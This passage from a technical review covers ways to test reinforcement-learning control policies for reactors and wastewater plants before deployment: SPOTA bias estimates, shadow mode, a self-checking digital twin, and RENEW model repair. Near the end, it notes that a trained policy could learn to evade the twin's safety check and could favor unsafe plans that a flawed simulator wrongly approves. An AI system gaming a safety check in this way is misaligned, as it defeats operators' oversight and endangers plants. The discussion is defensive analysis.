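The average difference tends to overstate the candidate's true loss because each reference has trained on the simulators used for the comparison and the candidate has not. Suppose the heated reactor's temperature is 300 + bu, where b is 9 or 11 with equal probability, and each kelvin above 350 K incurs a penalty of 0.2. If both training simulators have b = 9, the candidate chooses u = 5.556. The following table compares the candidate with references trained on fresh pairs of simulators.

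| b in the fresh pair | Probability | Reference's return | Candidate's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 25% | 5.556 | 5.556 | 0 |
| 9 and 11 | 50% | 4.545 | 4.444 | 0.101 |
| 11 and 11 | 25% | 4.545 | 3.333 | 1.212 |

The average difference is 0.354, while the candidate's true loss over the whole distribution is 0.101. The excess of 0.253 is the bias b for sets of two simulators, and larger sets reduce it.

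Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA on two laboratory robots, one balancing a ball on a plate and the other a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials with the real ball and none of 10 with the real pole. SPOTA's policies transferred in most cases, but so did those from EPOpt, which also randomizes the simulator but does not test for bias. The trials are therefore stronger evidence for randomization than for SPOTA's bias estimator.

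The bound also depends on how well the references train. If the algorithm can't improve on the candidate, the differences shrink and the candidate looks better than it is. Training the references takes a lot of computing too. If each training run took as long as the main distillation experiment by van Kalmthout and colleagues, ten references in each of four rounds would take almost a year, although the references can train in parallel.

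SPOTA assumes that the plant belongs to the distribution of simulators. If every simulator of the heated reactor contains the false term and b is always 10, the candidate and all the references settle at u = 5.25. The estimated loss is then zero, and the plant runs at 352.5 K. Muratore, Eilers and colleagues later used returns from the real system to adjust the distribution (*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, 2020). That can correct a badly chosen range, but it requires running policies on the plant, which a test before deployment is meant to avoid.

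### Shadow mode

Shadow mode, which Yunus and colleagues suggested for their digester policy, tests a policy on live measurements while operators keep control. This reveals problems that simulators often leave out, such as missing sensor values, late data and recommendations that operators consider unsafe. It also shows how often the plant operates outside the simulator's training range, as the digester did almost every day.

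Shadow mode doesn't show how the plant would respond to actions that the operators did not take. Suppose the wastewater policy was trained in the model where dosing raises phosphate. That model is accurate at the doses the existing controller gives, so its predictions would stay correct through months of shadow operation, even as the policy made the harmful recommendation to stop the extra dosing. The policy is also never tested in the states that its own actions would produce, so slow failures such as a souring digester stay hidden.

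When operators take the actions a policy would have taken, the results provide some evidence of how it would perform. But operators may take those actions mainly when the plant is easy to run, and under one fixed controller the actions may never occur unless engineers deliberately vary the plant's inputs.

### A wastewater system that can refuse to answer

The system in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* screens plans that operators propose, not RL policies. It checks whether a predicted quantity, such as nitrous oxide, stays below a limit, and abstains when a plan has too little support in the data. For supported plans, it also checks the simulator's consistency by predicting the whole plan in one run, then again in segments split at the largest jumps in the controls or the inflow. A perfect simulator would give the same peak either way. If the full run stays below the limit but a segmented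 run crosses it, the system rejects the plan and reports the event where it made the split.

The test replayed records from the Avedøre and Agtrup plants, and the system committed to each decision before it saw what the plant did. The published rates and costs imply the following counts, out of 64 plans at Avedøre and 24 at Agtrup.

| Plant and rule | Unsafe plans approved | Safe plans refused |
|---|---|---|
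| Avedøre, support score only | 17 | 0 |
| Avedøre, support score and self-check | 3 | 27 |
| Agtrup, support score only | 2 | 2 |
| Agtrup, support score and self-check | 0 | 7 |
| Agtrup, with some refused plans reopened | 0 | 5 |

At Avedøre, the support score alone passed 17 unsafe plans, more than a quarter of the total. The self-check flagged 14 of them but also rejected 27 safe plans. The replay evaluates each plan by what the plant did next, so it can't test plans that were never carried out.

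One study checked control plans in Benchmark Simulation Model No. 2 (BSM2), a simulator built from the standard equations for biological treatment. Of 27 plans that saved energy by lowering oxygen, 17 were unsafe in BSM2, but the learned simulator had passed 15 of them. The safe plans saved a median of 2.4% of aeration energy, while the unsafe ones saved up to about 7%. An RL policy rewarded for saving energy would favor the unsafe plans that the learned simulator passes, because they can appear to save more.

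In a larger test with plans of 16 steps, the learned simulator wrongly passed 187 unsafe plans. The self-check caught 93 of them but also blocked 16 of 653 safe plans. Cutting each plan once in the middle caught 20. With plans of 24 steps, the self-check caught none of 194 such plans. A simulator can be consistent with itself and still be wrong, so passing this test is weak evidence that a long plan is safe.

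The paper also warns that an operator could evade the check by avoiding large, sudden changes in the controls. An RL policy trained with a penalty for rejected plans could learn to do the same without anyone intending it, so the check is safer as a final test outside the training loop. All the evidence from the real plants comes from replay, so the benefit of acting on the system's advice is unknown.

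### Repairing the model

Once a test has found an error, engineers usually collect more data or keep the policy away from the region. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose correcting the model with human judgments. A person sees two simulated transitions and picks the more physically realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because a person asked which run did better at the task might prefer the one that cheats. If ℓ(σ) is the log-probability that the model gives to a transition σ, the modelled chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is

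$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma_0)-\ell(\sigma_1))}}$$

Training adjusts the model to match the recorded choices, so the model assigns higher probability to realistic transitions. RENEW most often queries states where an ensemble's predictions differ, and it recomputes those differences after each round.

RENEW was more efficient than asking about states at random. With 1,600 comparisons on a ten-by-ten maze, it raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while random questions raised it to 93.2%. On a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the original model, but random questions made it worse. Each comparison carries little information, so learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match one learned from 1,000 recorded transitions.

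A program that knew the true dynamics made all the choices, so the experiments do not show how well people would choose. They also measured prediction error and ensemble disagreement but did not test whether policies trained in the repaired models performed better.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues target obvious violations, such as an object passing through a wall, rather than fine points of thermodynamics. An engineer could recognize a tank that makes more product than its feed allows, but not a reactor temperature that is 2 K too low. People can also be unsure of the right answer, as with the Avedøre simulator's prediction that more oxygen raises ammonium. If every network in the ensemble has learned the same wrong effect of dosing, their predictions won't differ enough to trigger a RENEW query about it.
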